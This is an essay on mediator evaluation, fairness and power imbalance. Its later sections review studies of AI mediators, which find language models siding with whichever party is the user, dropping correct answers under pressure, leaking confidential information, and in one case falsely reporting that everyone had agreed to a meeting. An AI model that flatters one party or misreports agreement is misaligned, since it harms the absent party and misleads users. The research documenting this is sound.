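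Results were worse for "directing", a separate group of behaviours that included enforcing ground rules, explaining one parent to the other and advocating one parent's ideas. Parents with more directive mediators felt less respected and less listened to, and over the next year they filed more hostile motions against each other. This might mean that parents tolerate a mediator with opinions but not one who takes sides. However, the score combines advocacy with policing interruptions, so we can't tell which of them explains the worse results.

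When mediators reflected parents' feelings and interests, the parents reached fewer agreements but became more able to work together. A couple who will share decisions about a child for ten years could easily be better off with that result. Ana and Ben have less to gain from being able to work together, because they may never meet again once the money is paid.

Parents also reacted differently to caucusing than people in the small claims cases, who had felt pressured. Parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to report that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also left with less hope and less belief that they could work with the other parent, which a mediator would have missed if she had checked only her own ratings.

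### Why being heard may matter more than being judged

Research on *procedural justice*, which is how fair people find the way a decision was reached, apart from the outcome, offers one explanation for why people accept some evaluations and resent others. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported experiments with simulated legal disputes. Both winners and losers tended to find a procedure fairer when each side presented its own case than when the decision-maker ran the investigation.

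Thibaut and Walker distinguished *process control*, which is influence over which facts and arguments the decision-maker hears, from *decision control*, which is influence over the result. They argued that people in a serious conflict will often give up decision control to an outsider as long as they keep process control. In their view, people want to present their case mainly because it should lead to a fairer result.

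Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also care about having a *voice*, a chance to put their side, because it shows that someone in authority takes them seriously. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment in which students had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still found it fairer than those who never spoke.

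In mediation the parties keep decision control whatever the mediator says, so the theory suggests that Ben will judge her mostly by whether she let him tell his story and took it into account. She would fail that test if she gave an opinion after ten minutes. She could pass it, even with an opinion that goes against him on the point, if she began with his reasons for leaving in May and explained why a court might not accept them.

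Ohio parties found the process fairer when the mediator evaluated the merits, and less fair when she recommended a settlement. This may be because she has to go through each side's arguments to assess the merits, whereas "take €500" doesn't show that she listened to anybody. Nobody in these studies tested that explanation directly, but Wissler's divorce studies give it some indirect support. In Maine, people whose mediators frequently summarised what they had said found the process fairer, whether or not they settled. In Ohio, this was true only of those who didn't settle, and so had no agreement that could have made them feel better about the process.

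A process that feels fair can still produce a bad deal. The tenant in Stark's example, who settled without knowing that she could claim double her deposit, might still have rated her mediators highly for listening. The task force's outcome categories cover settlement and what people thought, but not whether an evaluation was correct. A wrong estimate can also lead to a settlement, so a mediator who gives wrong opinions confidently and courteously could do well on most of the measures in this literature.

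### Why these studies can't settle cause and effect

Nearly all of this evidence comes from watching or questioning mediators who chose when to evaluate. If they save their opinions for difficult cases, evaluation will look worse than it is. Suppose a court has 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones, and an evaluation raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in both. The mediators evaluate in 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones. Hard cases then make up 80% of the evaluated group but only 20% of the rest, so the evaluated cases could settle less often even though evaluation helped.

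| | Mediator evaluates | Mediator doesn't evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 18 of 20 settle (90%) | 64 of 80 settle (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 32 of 80 settle (40%) | 6 of 20 settle (30%) |
| All disputes | 50 of 100 settle (50%) | 70 of 100 settle (70%) |

Evaluation helps in every kind of case, but the bottom row alone makes it look as if evaluation cuts settlement by 20 points. Something similar probably happened in a study of community mediation by Zubek and colleagues (1992), which found fewer agreements when mediators applied more pressure. The researchers suspected that stubborn parties had both provoked the pressure and prevented the agreement.

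Evaluation can also look better than it is because of when mediators use it and which parties seek it. The one mediator Klerman and Klerman studied made her own proposal only when she thought the parties were stuck or that a proposal could close the gap, and not when they were very far apart. Parties who choose an evaluative mediator because they want an opinion will probably like getting one.

Researchers can control for differences between cases if they have measured them. Charkoudian's team controlled for earlier calls to the police and for what people thought of mediation beforehand. In Maryland, the parties mostly got whichever mediator was on duty, so it is less likely that mediators were deliberately matched to cases, but a mediator could still have changed her approach once she saw how hard the case was. The team also controlled for how the parties behaved during the session, such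 as how often they attacked each other. That could hide part of the effect they wanted to measure, because a mediator's unwelcome opinion may provoke those attacks.

The best remedy would be an experiment Wissler describes, in which researchers randomly assign disputes to mediation with or without an evaluation and keep everything else the same. She doubts that human mediators could do this, because nobody can mediate properly while following a script regardless of what the parties do.

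Simulations come closer to that design, but they leave out much of what makes a dispute hard. In a simulated sales negotiation from 1984, the two sides did better jointly when the mediator proposed terms, but they had only about an hour and would have got nothing without a complete agreement. In a simulated labour dispute from 1975, a mediator who suggested a compromise got no more settlements overall than one who just gave the negotiators a short break. The suggestion helped when negotiators had to answer to the people they represented, but so did teaching them to paraphrase each other. In a simulated quarrel between roommates, people who saw their mediator as controlling also rated her as more competent, which is nearly the opposite of what Charkoudian's team found among people with real money at stake.

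Wissler argues that agreement among many studies in different settings makes a real effect more likely, because each setting has its own distortions. That is reasonable for distortions that vary between settings. It works less well if mediators nearly everywhere hold back their opinions until a case gets difficult, because nearly all the studies will then be wrong in the same direction.

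## Unequal parties: does evaluation protect the weaker one?

An evaluation that changes little for the average party could still matter a lot to someone who is poor, badly informed or frightened. So far, Ana and Ben have been equals. Suppose instead that Ana owns a restaurant and the flat above it. Ben works for her as a cook and writes the local language slowly. He used to rent the flat, and Ana kept his €900 deposit when he moved out.

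A *power imbalance* exists when one party can get better terms for reasons unrelated to the strength of the claim. Ana has at least five such advantages over Ben, and a mediator's view of the merits would help him counter some of them much more than others.

| Source | Ben's position | What a prediction of the court result could do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | He needs the deposit this week, and Ana can wait a year | Little, because he may know he would win and still be unable to wait |
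| Information | Ana has handled many deposits, and he has never read the rules | A lot, if the prediction is right |
| Fluency | Ana tells a clear story with dates, and his is true but muddled | Help or harm, depending on whether the mediator looks past the telling |
| Status | He is used to doing what she says | Some good, because a neutral person's support makes it easier to disagree with the boss |
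| Fear | He thinks she will cut his shifts if he presses her | Almost nothing, and it could provoke her |

An example shows why the first two rows differ. Suppose again that a court would award Ben all €900 or nothing, that a trial would cost each side €100, and that Ana knows his real chance of winning is 80%. She will pay up to 0.8 × 900 + 100 = €820. If Ben wrongly puts his chance at 30%, he will take as little as 0.3 × 900 − 100 = €170. An accurate prediction raises his minimum to €620 and moves the middle of the bargaining range from €495 to €720.

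Now suppose Ben knows his chances but would rather have €300 today than wait nine months for a trial. The range runs from €300 to €820, with a midpoint of €560. Telling Ben that he would probably win doesn't change it. The mediator could recommend €720, which might embarrass Ana into paying more, but she knows that Ben can't wait.

### The risks of silence and of prejudice

In *The Mediation Alternative*, Grillo (1991) criticised compulsory mediation between separating parents. She objected to mediators who steer people away from past wrongs and towards future arrangements, and who treat anger as an obstacle. A rule against discussing fault protects whoever was at fault, though it sounds neutral. If Ana left the heating broken all winter and the mediator wants to discuss only future arrangements, Ben loses his best argument without any similar loss to Ana.

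Stempel holds that a mediator who stays silent helps the stronger party. Suppose Ana's account is clearer than Ben's, so the discussion starts from hers. She makes the first offer because Ben doesn't know what to ask for, and when he accepts €200, the mediator writes it down without comment.

Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985), in *Fairness and Formality*, warned more broadly about informal ways of settling disputes. Drawing on social science, they argued that people act on their prejudices more readily in private, loosely structured talks than in a courtroom, where fixed rules and procedures keep reminding everyone to be fair, and that people with little power therefore run a greater risk in such talks. An experiment from 1972, described by LaFree and Rack (1996) in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, gives this some support. Researchers gave male law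 students a case containing both lawful and unlawful considerations and told them to use only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted to a bias then gave the unlawful ones less weight.

This argument counts against some kinds of evaluation as well as against silence. A mediator who explains the rule on deposits brings a little of the court's formality into the room, and Ben can check what she tells him. But a mediator who predicts the result has to decide whom to believe, and she does so in private, with no duty to give reasons and no appeal, which are the conditions Delgado and colleagues distrust. If she mistakes Ben's hesitation in a second language for evasiveness, her prediction will be too low, and Ana can then quote it against him. The Michigan mediators made that kind of judgment, without stating it, when they decided that the couple must have shut the basement door.

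### The MetroCourt study in Albuquerque

LaFree and Rack's MetroCourt study is the main attempt to measure the problem. They studied small claims of up to $5,000 in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991, comparing 312 cases that a judge decided with 154 that ended in a mediated payment. On average, defendants had to pay a similar share of the amount claimed, 65% in court and 61% in mediation.

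Anglo (non-Hispanic white) male claimants received 74% of what they claimed in court and 71% in mediation, while minority men, most of them Hispanic, received 55% and 40%. Some of this gap reflects the cases people brought. Minority claimants in mediation were less likely to have a lawyer or to be collecting business debts, which are usually successful claims. Once LaFree and Rack allowed for such differences, ethnicity no longer had a significant effect in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less than Anglo men in comparable cases, which would be €177 on a claim the size of Ben's. Minority women received about 15 points less, but that gap could be due to chance.

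The mediators worked in pairs, and the gap depended on who they were:

| Mediators | Anglo claimants received | Minority claimants received |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo | 72% (46 cases) | 37% (18 cases) |
| One Anglo, one minority | 76% (32 cases) | 41% (14 cases) |
| Two minority | 61% (27 cases) | 50% (16 cases) |

The mediation centre had trained these volunteers to avoid giving opinions on settlements or likely court results. The gaps therefore arose in mediation that was meant to contain no evaluation, so a mediator who withholds her opinions doesn't necessarily protect anyone from her prejudices. One case suggests how this can happen. A Hispanic man was suing his Anglo neighbours for vandalism. He had witnesses, and the neighbours had already confessed to most of the damage. The two mediators, both Anglo, reported that he was "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours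 work out what they wanted.

Stated opinions might not have helped him, since mediators who found him rigid might have predicted a poor result for him in court too. A prediction based on what the judges awarded would have been safer, because those judges treated similar claims alike. Two of the three judges belonged to minorities, so other courts may differ. LaFree and Rack leave the choice open. They write that if mediation is supposed to reproduce court results, mediators should tell people what a court would probably do, and if it is an alternative to court, mediators should make that difference clear.

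Limited evidence suggests that mediators' predictions don't necessarily hurt the weaker side. In the 1980s, Neil Vidmar studied small claims sessions in which mediators made predictions. According to LaFree and Rack, he found that consumers and tenants did as well as their more powerful opponents, once he allowed for what defendants had admitted owing at the start. However, the sessions in this line of research lasted only ten to thirty minutes, and Vidmar compared the parties by economic role, not ethnicity.

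The mediators were probably not the only cause of the Albuquerque gap. Defendants conceded less to minority claimants from the beginning. Minority claimants were also twice as likely (26% against 12.5%) to settle for something other than money, such as a repair, and they tended to be more satisfied when they did. LaFree and Rack left those cases out of the money figures because they couldn't put a reliable price on them. In one case, an Anglo businessman had damaged a Hispanic jeweller's belt buckle. She accepted a settlement without payment and called herself "very satisfied", a rating that didn't show the discomfort she said she had felt about confronting him.

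The results for women don't fit a simple account of power either. Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men as claimants, and paid somewhat less as respondents. When both mediators were women, minority women received on average 6% of what they claimed, but there were only six such cases. LaFree and Rack suspect that the women mediators tried harder to reach some agreement, even one without money.

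The groups in the table are small too, and all the cases come from one city. Parties could refuse mediation, and claimants with lawyers refused more often, so the two sets of cases weren't fully comparable. Later research has not resolved this. Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, introduces a review by Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler, which concludes that we still don't know whether informal dispute resolution encourages prejudice.

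### Employees and their employers

If Ben thought Ana had cut his shifts because of where he was born, he would also have a discrimination claim. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, offers mediation for such claims. It says its mediators use reality testing and ask people to reverse roles, but do not give an opinion. It has also trained them in "leveling the playing field", because of a perception that employees might do better with a lawyer. In a survey of the programme published by the EEOC, 79% of employees and 87% of employers were satisfied with the fairness of the session.

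*What's Going On in Mediation* (McDermott and Obar, 2004) compared the methods mediators had used in settled claims from the same programme. Some mediators had been purely evaluative despite the programme's policy. Employees rated those mediators lower on every measure, while employers' ratings mostly did not differ by style.

An employer usually comes with a lawyer or a personnel manager who has heard predictions about court outcomes before. An employee who comes alone may hear from the only neutral person in the room that her experience of discrimination is worth little in court. Wissler found a similar split in her review. Evaluation generally improved lawyers' opinions of mediation or left them unchanged, but it had mixed effects on the parties' opinions.

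Other writers usually cite McDermott and Obar for the opposite result on money, that employees tended to receive larger settlements when the mediator evaluated the claim. If evaluation caused this, employees may have received the most money with the mediators they liked least. But mediators may also evaluate more when a claim is large or the employee has a lawyer, and either would raise the payment anyway. The study also covered only settled claims, so it leaves out any employee who heard a discouraging forecast and left without settling.

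### Abuse, and when to stop

Fear is a separate problem, because an opinion on who is right doesn't make a frightened person free to bargain. *Coercive control* is a pattern in which one person dominates another's daily life through threats, surveillance, isolation or control of money, with or without physical violence. A victim may accept bad terms because refusing is dangerous, and may seem calm and cooperative while doing so.

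Mediators try to detect this by *screening*. Before any joint meeting, they talk to each party alone and ask specific questions, such as whether their partner checks their phone or has stopped them from leaving the house, and what they think will happen tonight if they disagree with him today. They ask about specific acts because many people don't describe what happened to them as abuse. In *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (2011), Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues had parents fill in a questionnaire about such acts. Mediators who relied on their clinic's usual screening missed about half of the cases in which a parent had reported violence on the questionnaire.

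Opinions differ about what to do when screening finds abuse. Krieger's *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases* (2002) argues that compulsory mediation turns abuse back into a private matter, makes abusers less accountable and exposes victims to further harm. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) argues that court can be terrible for victims too. One woman said ten years later that being cross-examined during her divorce was still the worst experience of her life. The article supports letting victims mediate if mediators screen for violence, watch for power imbalances and put the two people in separate rooms when necessary.

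*Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomised trial of that proposal, run with a family court programme in Washington, DC. The trial covered 196 cases in which parents had reported high levels of violence or abuse but were each willing to mediate. The researchers randomly assigned the cases to court, mediation by video, or *shuttle mediation*, in which the mediator walks between two rooms. Parents were generally more satisfied with mediation than with court, and mediated cases ended sooner. A year later, the researchers found no clear difference in further violence.

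This is much better evidence than either side had before, but it applies to volunteers in a protected building, with trained staff who knew about the abuse. It doesn't support compulsory mediation, which Krieger criticized. The trial also compared settings rather than mediation styles, so it doesn't show whether a mediator should evaluate in such cases.

The *Model Standards* say that a mediator who learns of domestic abuse or violence between the parties must take appropriate steps, which can include postponing, withdrawing from or ending the mediation. To do this, the mediator has to assess whether the two people can currently bargain safely and freely. That assessment doesn't settle the dispute itself, such as who should keep the house, and an abusive husband may still be right about a disputed fact, such as what the car cost.

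The two judgments also need different evidence. A mediator can stop because of a serious possibility that only one side has raised, since waiting for proof could get someone hurt. Giving a verdict on fault on the same basis would be reckless. She also doesn't have to give both parties her reasons for stopping. She can tell them that mediation isn't suitable for their case, whereas telling a husband what his wife disclosed could put the wife in danger.

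Ben's case is milder, but the same distinction applies. If Ana says "Keep this up and don't bother coming in on Monday", the mediator can call that a threat and refuse to continue while it stands, without saying anything about who should get the €900. But stopping in effect favors Ana, because she still has the money. A mediator who ends the session should at least tell Ben where he can get legal help and how to bring a claim.

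### Unequal parties in front of an AI

Fluency matters even more in a written mediation than it does in person. Ana sends four tidy paragraphs, while Ben sends one long sentence and nobody can see him struggling for words. Text hides faces and accents, which might have helped some claimants in Albuquerque, but the way people write still reveals a lot about them.

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested how language models judged the writers of short texts in either African American English or standard American English. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted writers of African American English more often, although the prompts never mentioned race. Those models are now old, and the trials contained almost no evidence, so we can't infer from the experiment how a current model would treat Ben. But it shows that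 how a party writes can affect a model's judgment. Models may also favour whoever sounds more certain.

An AI mediator can reduce this advantage before it evaluates anything. It could ask both parties the same questions about dates, payments and documents, let Ben answer in his first language, and give each a plain summary to correct. If it then makes a prediction, it should use the corrected summaries and the documents, and ignore the original messages. Ana would get the same help, so she would have little reason to call it favouritism.

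A harder problem arises if Ana's company manages many flats and chose or pays for the AI. Even if nobody has told the system to favour landlords, the company will use it in hundreds of disputes and Ben in only one. The legal scholar Marc Galanter called such parties *repeat players* and *one-shot players*, and argued in 1974 that repeat players do better because they know the process and can plan across many cases. A debt-collection lawyer in Albuquerque told LaFree and Rack that she preferred mediation and let people say what they could afford, because "you get more that way".

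Human mediation did not make this advantage worse overall. Four of LaFree and Rack's six measures of repeat-player status affected results in court, but only one did in mediation. With an AI mediator, however, Ana's company could rehearse by submitting twenty versions of its story to the same model and keeping the one that produced the best prediction. Debt collectors in Albuquerque could not do this with a human mediator. Ben should know who pays for the system and be able to refuse its predictions without losing access to mediation. An outsider could also repeat LaFree and Rack's comparison on the company's cases, to see what share of their claims tenants recover with the AI and in court.

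A controlling partner may want a verdict more than a settlement. Suppose a man who reads his wife's messages asks an AI mediator whether she was wrong to go out without telling him. He can cite a verdict against her as neutral for months, and he may punish her for a verdict against him. He could also ask when she isn't there and get the kind of judgment on an absent person that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude.

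Screening is also harder for software. An AI can open a private chat with the wife, but it can't tell whether her husband is sitting beside her or will read the conversation later. A full written record would let an outsider check the mediator for bias, but it could also put her in danger. A service that accepts couples needs trained people who speak to each partner separately before the AI starts and who can end the mediation by sending both the same brief notice. It should also keep the wife's screening answers out of any record her husband can open.

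## Can an AI judge fairly between two people?

An AI mediating between two flatmates, Ana and Ben, could favour whichever of them was talking to it, even if they had equal means and equal command of the language. In tests on written disputes, models have often told each side in turn that it did nothing wrong. They do better when they read both accounts together and can't tell which one comes from the user, but their verdicts can still be wrong even without this bias.

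### Why a chatbot tends to side with its user

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking, probably comes largely from the way developers train chat assistants. They first train a model to imitate good responses to a user's requests, and then reward it for responses that people prefer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that both steps assume a single user. The usual format for a conversation has one slot for "the user", and the second step typically reduces all preferences to one score for each response. When Ana and Ben share a chat, the software normally puts both their messages into that slot, each with the sender's name in front. In training, a response that pleased Ben could score well even if it was unfair to Ana.

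*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,445 requests for advice from training datasets that record which of two responses a rater preferred. The preferred response validated the user's feelings or point of view in 38% of cases, and the rejected one in 33%. The gap is small, but training on many such comparisons pushes a model toward validating the user, and the absent party never gets to rate the advice. A chatbot also lacks a reason for restraint that a friend advising Ben might have, since the friend may know Ana too and may have to face her afterwards. People who hear that they were right also become less willing to apologise.

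### The side-swap test

If a chatbot tells Ben that he was right to leave in May, he can't tell from that one answer whether it is flattering him. A *side-swap test* can show whether it is. The tester gives the model the same dispute twice, once as Ben would tell it and once as Ana would, and compares the verdicts. If the model tells each of them that they have the better case, one verdict must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

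The test works best with a comparative question, such as "Which of us is more at fault?", because the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. Ben and Ana could each ask "Did I do anything wrong?" and both fairly be told "no", for example if a lost message caused the whole quarrel.

To use invented numbers, suppose a model judges 100 disputes, each told once by each person. In 30 of them it backs the narrator both times, so at most 70 of its verdicts can reflect the merits. Suppose we also know the right answer in every dispute, and 50 of those 70 verdicts are correct.

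| How the model answers the two tellings | Disputes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the narrator both times | 30 | 30 of 60 |
| Names the same person both times, correctly | 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Names the same person both times, wrongly | 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Total | 100 | 130 of 200 |

When asked once, this model answers correctly 65% of the time. When it names the same person in both tellings, it is correct 71% of the time (50 out of 70), which is better but far from reliable. A model that always sided with the person claiming money would pass the side-swap test in all 100 disputes without considering the arguments.

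### A test on Reddit quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, first released in 2025. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. Readers had cleared the writer in every post. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to retell each story from the opponent's side, then gave both versions to eleven models and told them to answer only whether the narrator was at fault.

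The latest version of the study covers models tested between March and September 2025. On average, these models cleared both narrators in 48% of disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, and a small Llama model, the worst of the group, in 68%. A model that answered by coin toss would clear both narrators 25% of the time, so the average shows a strong bias towards the narrator. However, the measure doesn't detect the opposite bias, because a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of zero.

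Models can also take someone's side without giving a verdict. When they could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' descriptions of the situation without challenging their assumptions in 76% of disputes on average. GPT-5 did this in 81%, although its verdicts were among the most consistent. Such a mediator might decline to say who was right about June's rent, yet assume in its private chat with Ben that Ana kept his money, and in its private chat with Ana that Ben walked out on her.

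The researchers also compared how the models and human commenters responded to 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models validated the writer's feelings or point of view 50 percentage points more often than the commenters did.

Some of the contradictory verdicts may come from the test itself. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) checked the retold stories and found that 52% had lost important details. If GPT-4o's retelling left out a promise that the opponent had broken, a model that clears the opponent may be judging a different story fairly. When Wang used only the faithful retellings, the share of disputes in which the model cleared both sides fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, cleared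 both sides less often than the same company's V3 (49% against 66%).

Real people also leave things out, and some tell a story better than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only how a conflict was presented. Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range one would expect from asking the same question again. Telling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%, mostly in morally ambiguous cases. Models often blamed narrators more when they added justifications for what they had done, so Ben could lose a close verdict by defending himself.

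### What the model knows about its user

An assistant may know one party much better than the other. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without a stored profile of each student. The profile increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. If Ana has used an assistant for a year and Ben has never used it, they should choose another mediator or switch off its memory of her.

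Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, asked seven models to comment on what "the narrator" had done in 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. Then they sent the models the same posts as if the user had written them. Between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments disappeared when the narrator was the user. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.

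A difference in the prompts may explain part of this drop, because the researchers asked for comments on the narrator but sent the users' messages without any such request. That doesn't affect their second comparison, in which they sent the same messages again and told the model how the user had been feeling. If the user had been lonely, the share of criticism that disappeared rose by another 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress added 10.3 points, and even joy added 7.8.

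On a separate set of posts expressing unpopular opinions, models often took no position when the user was upset, which Li and colleagues call *evasive sycophancy*. A mediator may have good reasons not to take a position, but whether it takes one shouldn't depend on who is sad. If Ben mentions in his caucus that he has been lonely since he moved out, and Ana sticks to the facts in hers, the AI might hold back its criticism of Ben but not of Ana, and neither of them would be able to tell.

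In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer models on 1,000 of the pairs from ELEPHANT. They tested the models through the chat app that the public uses, in May 2026, and through the programming interface that developers use to build a model into their own software.

| Model | Cleared both sides through the programming interface | Cleared both sides in the chat app |
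|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides more often in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may add instructions that make the models warmer in their apps, though the experiment can't show which feature is responsible. They also suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may partly reflect Chinese culture's emphasis on harmony. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the same Chinese company provides both versions.

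The apps gave the same result in all three attempts for 91% of pairs, so chance explains little of these results. But the models had to answer without explaining their reasoning, and the retold stories came from the set that Wang criticised. The rates might be lower with better stories and time to reason.

If Ben asks a chatbot about Ana on his own, the app column is closer to what he will get. A mediation service would more likely use the programming interface and add its own instructions, which could change the result in either direction, so its developer can't rely on either column and needs to run a side-swap test on the finished service.

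### Why a crowd's verdict is a weak standard

Like Ben's chatbot, the Reddit readers usually heard only one party's account before they voted. If the opponent had written the post, the vote might have gone the other way, so how often a model agrees with the Reddit verdict isn't a reliable measure of how often the model is right.

Both Cheng and colleagues and Klem and Peters also warn that the verdicts reflect one online community and its largely Western culture. A model that predicted those verdicts perfectly might be of some use to a mediator in a quarrel between two of the forum's regular readers, but much less in a family with different ideas about what children owe their parents.

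Li and colleagues also object that a model that clears someone the crowd blamed may be flattering the user, or it may just have different moral standards. So they compared each model's response to the user with the same model's judgment of a "narrator". The judgments of the narrator also varied widely between models. On the same 200 posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with the narrator in 94% and a small Qwen model in 58%, so the two must have disagreed about at least 36% of the posts. Flattery can't explain most of that disagreement, because neither model was speaking to the person it judged.

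The side-swap test avoids much of this problem because it compares a model with itself. Cheng and colleagues still needed the crowd to pick out disputes where one side seemed clearly at fault. Without that step, some of the disputes might have involved no wrongdoing, and clearing both sides would have been reasonable.

The Reddit vote also covers only verdicts on fault, so the Reddit studies give no direct evidence about how well a model predicts court results. A model could be inconsistent about Ben's manners but quite good at estimating his award, or the reverse.

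### Reading both accounts together

In a shared conversation, an AI can read both sides, which Ben's private chatbot can't do. But how the AI receives the two sides matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with known answers and paired each model's answer with a different one from another model, including the reasoning behind both. In one condition, a user presented the rival answer as an objection to what the model had just said. In the other, the model received both answers at once and had to pick the better one.

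GPT-4.1 gave up a correct answer of its own in 24% of cases after an objection, but in only 13% when it compared the answer and the objection side by side. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 80% and 43%. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, kept more of their correct answers in the side-by-side comparison. The models also gave up fewer wrong answers that way, but on balance their accuracy improved more.

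Bare insistence made the models abandon correct answers even more often than a reasoned objection did. When a user just wrote that the answer should be a different one, the models gave up a correct answer 76% of the time on average.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than quarrels, and models that are no longer new, but it suggests that a shared chat doesn't automatically give both people the benefit of a side-by-side comparison. Suppose Ana writes first, the AI comments on the rent, and Ben then objects. Ben is challenging something the AI has already said, and the AI may give way to him because he spoke last. It would be safer to assess nothing until both have finished, and then compare their full accounts in a new session. For a similar reason, Kim and Khashabi recommend a new session to users who want a model to correct its mistakes.

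### The self-blinding study

Retelling a story changes both the user's identity and the content, so ELEPHANT can't fully separate flattery from the effect of a different story. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) solved this problem with 60 disputes, each with one set of facts and two accounts, one from each party's point of view. The disputes covered 15 categories, including shared flats, workplaces, loans, inheritance and custody.

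Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one labeled "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story". The model had to say in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them". The researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which gave four versions of each dispute and 240 prompts in all. A model that judged only the content would prefer the same account whichever label it had.

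Neither of the two models they tested did so. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the user in most and against the user in a minority. GPT-4.1's average shift was 9.34 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. A shift of this size would turn odds of 100 to 1 against Ben into more than 100 to 1 in his favour, with both accounts unchanged.

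Instructions did little to reduce the bias. Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore which side was the user's, or to estimate what they would have said if they hadn't known. These instructions made GPT-4.1 less biased but didn't remove its bias, and Qwen remained heavily biased. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. In a mediation, that instruction could move the unfairness from Ana to Ben.

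These models seem to have as much trouble as people do disregarding information they already have. But a fresh copy of the model, like the one that could keep Ana's secret out of a prediction, never receives the information. Christian and Mazor first gave the models a tool for consulting such a copy. In the disputes, the models rarely used the tool, and when they did, they often sent the copy too little information to decide anything.

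So the researchers prepared the copy's question themselves. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels that used random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and then showed the copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed that answer in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. This left much less bias than any of the instructions had.

Some bias remained because the original model could overrule its copy. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer in 83% of cases when it favoured the user, but in 76% when it favoured the opponent. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen the unbiased answer. Whether or not "knowingly" is the right word, a mediation service can avoid the problem by giving the copy's answer directly to both parties, so that the model that knows who is who can't change it.

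### Two people and one AI

A mediator also has to keep track of two people. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks that require this, using simulated employees in an organisation.

In one task, users gave instructions that sometimes conflicted, and the model had to follow the person with more authority. The best models nearly always chose the right instructions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100. But most models were worse at carrying out the instructions when the users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% with compatible instructions to 87% with conflicting ones.

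In another task, only some users were entitled to see confidential information, such as salaries, and others tried to get it by pretending to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything private, but scored only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to an answer.

The last task was to arrange a meeting among people who were free at different times. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. An older model, Llama 3 70B, sometimes reported that everyone had agreed even though one person had said they couldn't come. A mediator that made this mistake might write up a settlement that Ben had never accepted.

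None of these tasks required the model to judge who was right, and the simulated users were themselves language models. The rule for settling conflicts doesn't apply to mediation either, because two flatmates have no senior member, and a mediator between a cook and the owner of a restaurant shouldn't favour the owner because of her rank. The results are still relevant to skills that a mediator needs before it can judge anything. The privacy scores are the most worrying, because they suggest that a secret from Ana's caucus becomes less safe as the mediation goes on. This is another reason to keep the secret where the model can't access it instead of telling the model to protect it.

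More voices can also change a model's judgment. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked models to rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then put social pressure on them. The pressure took several forms:

- An argument for a nearby position, up to two points away, moved the models 30% to 50% of the way towards it. An argument for a position at least four points away moved them only 7% to 24% of the way.
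- Models generally gave more weight to a view when the researchers falsely presented it as the model's own earlier answer.
- In groups of four, the more capable models tended to resist a majority, but gave way when all three of the others disagreed with them.

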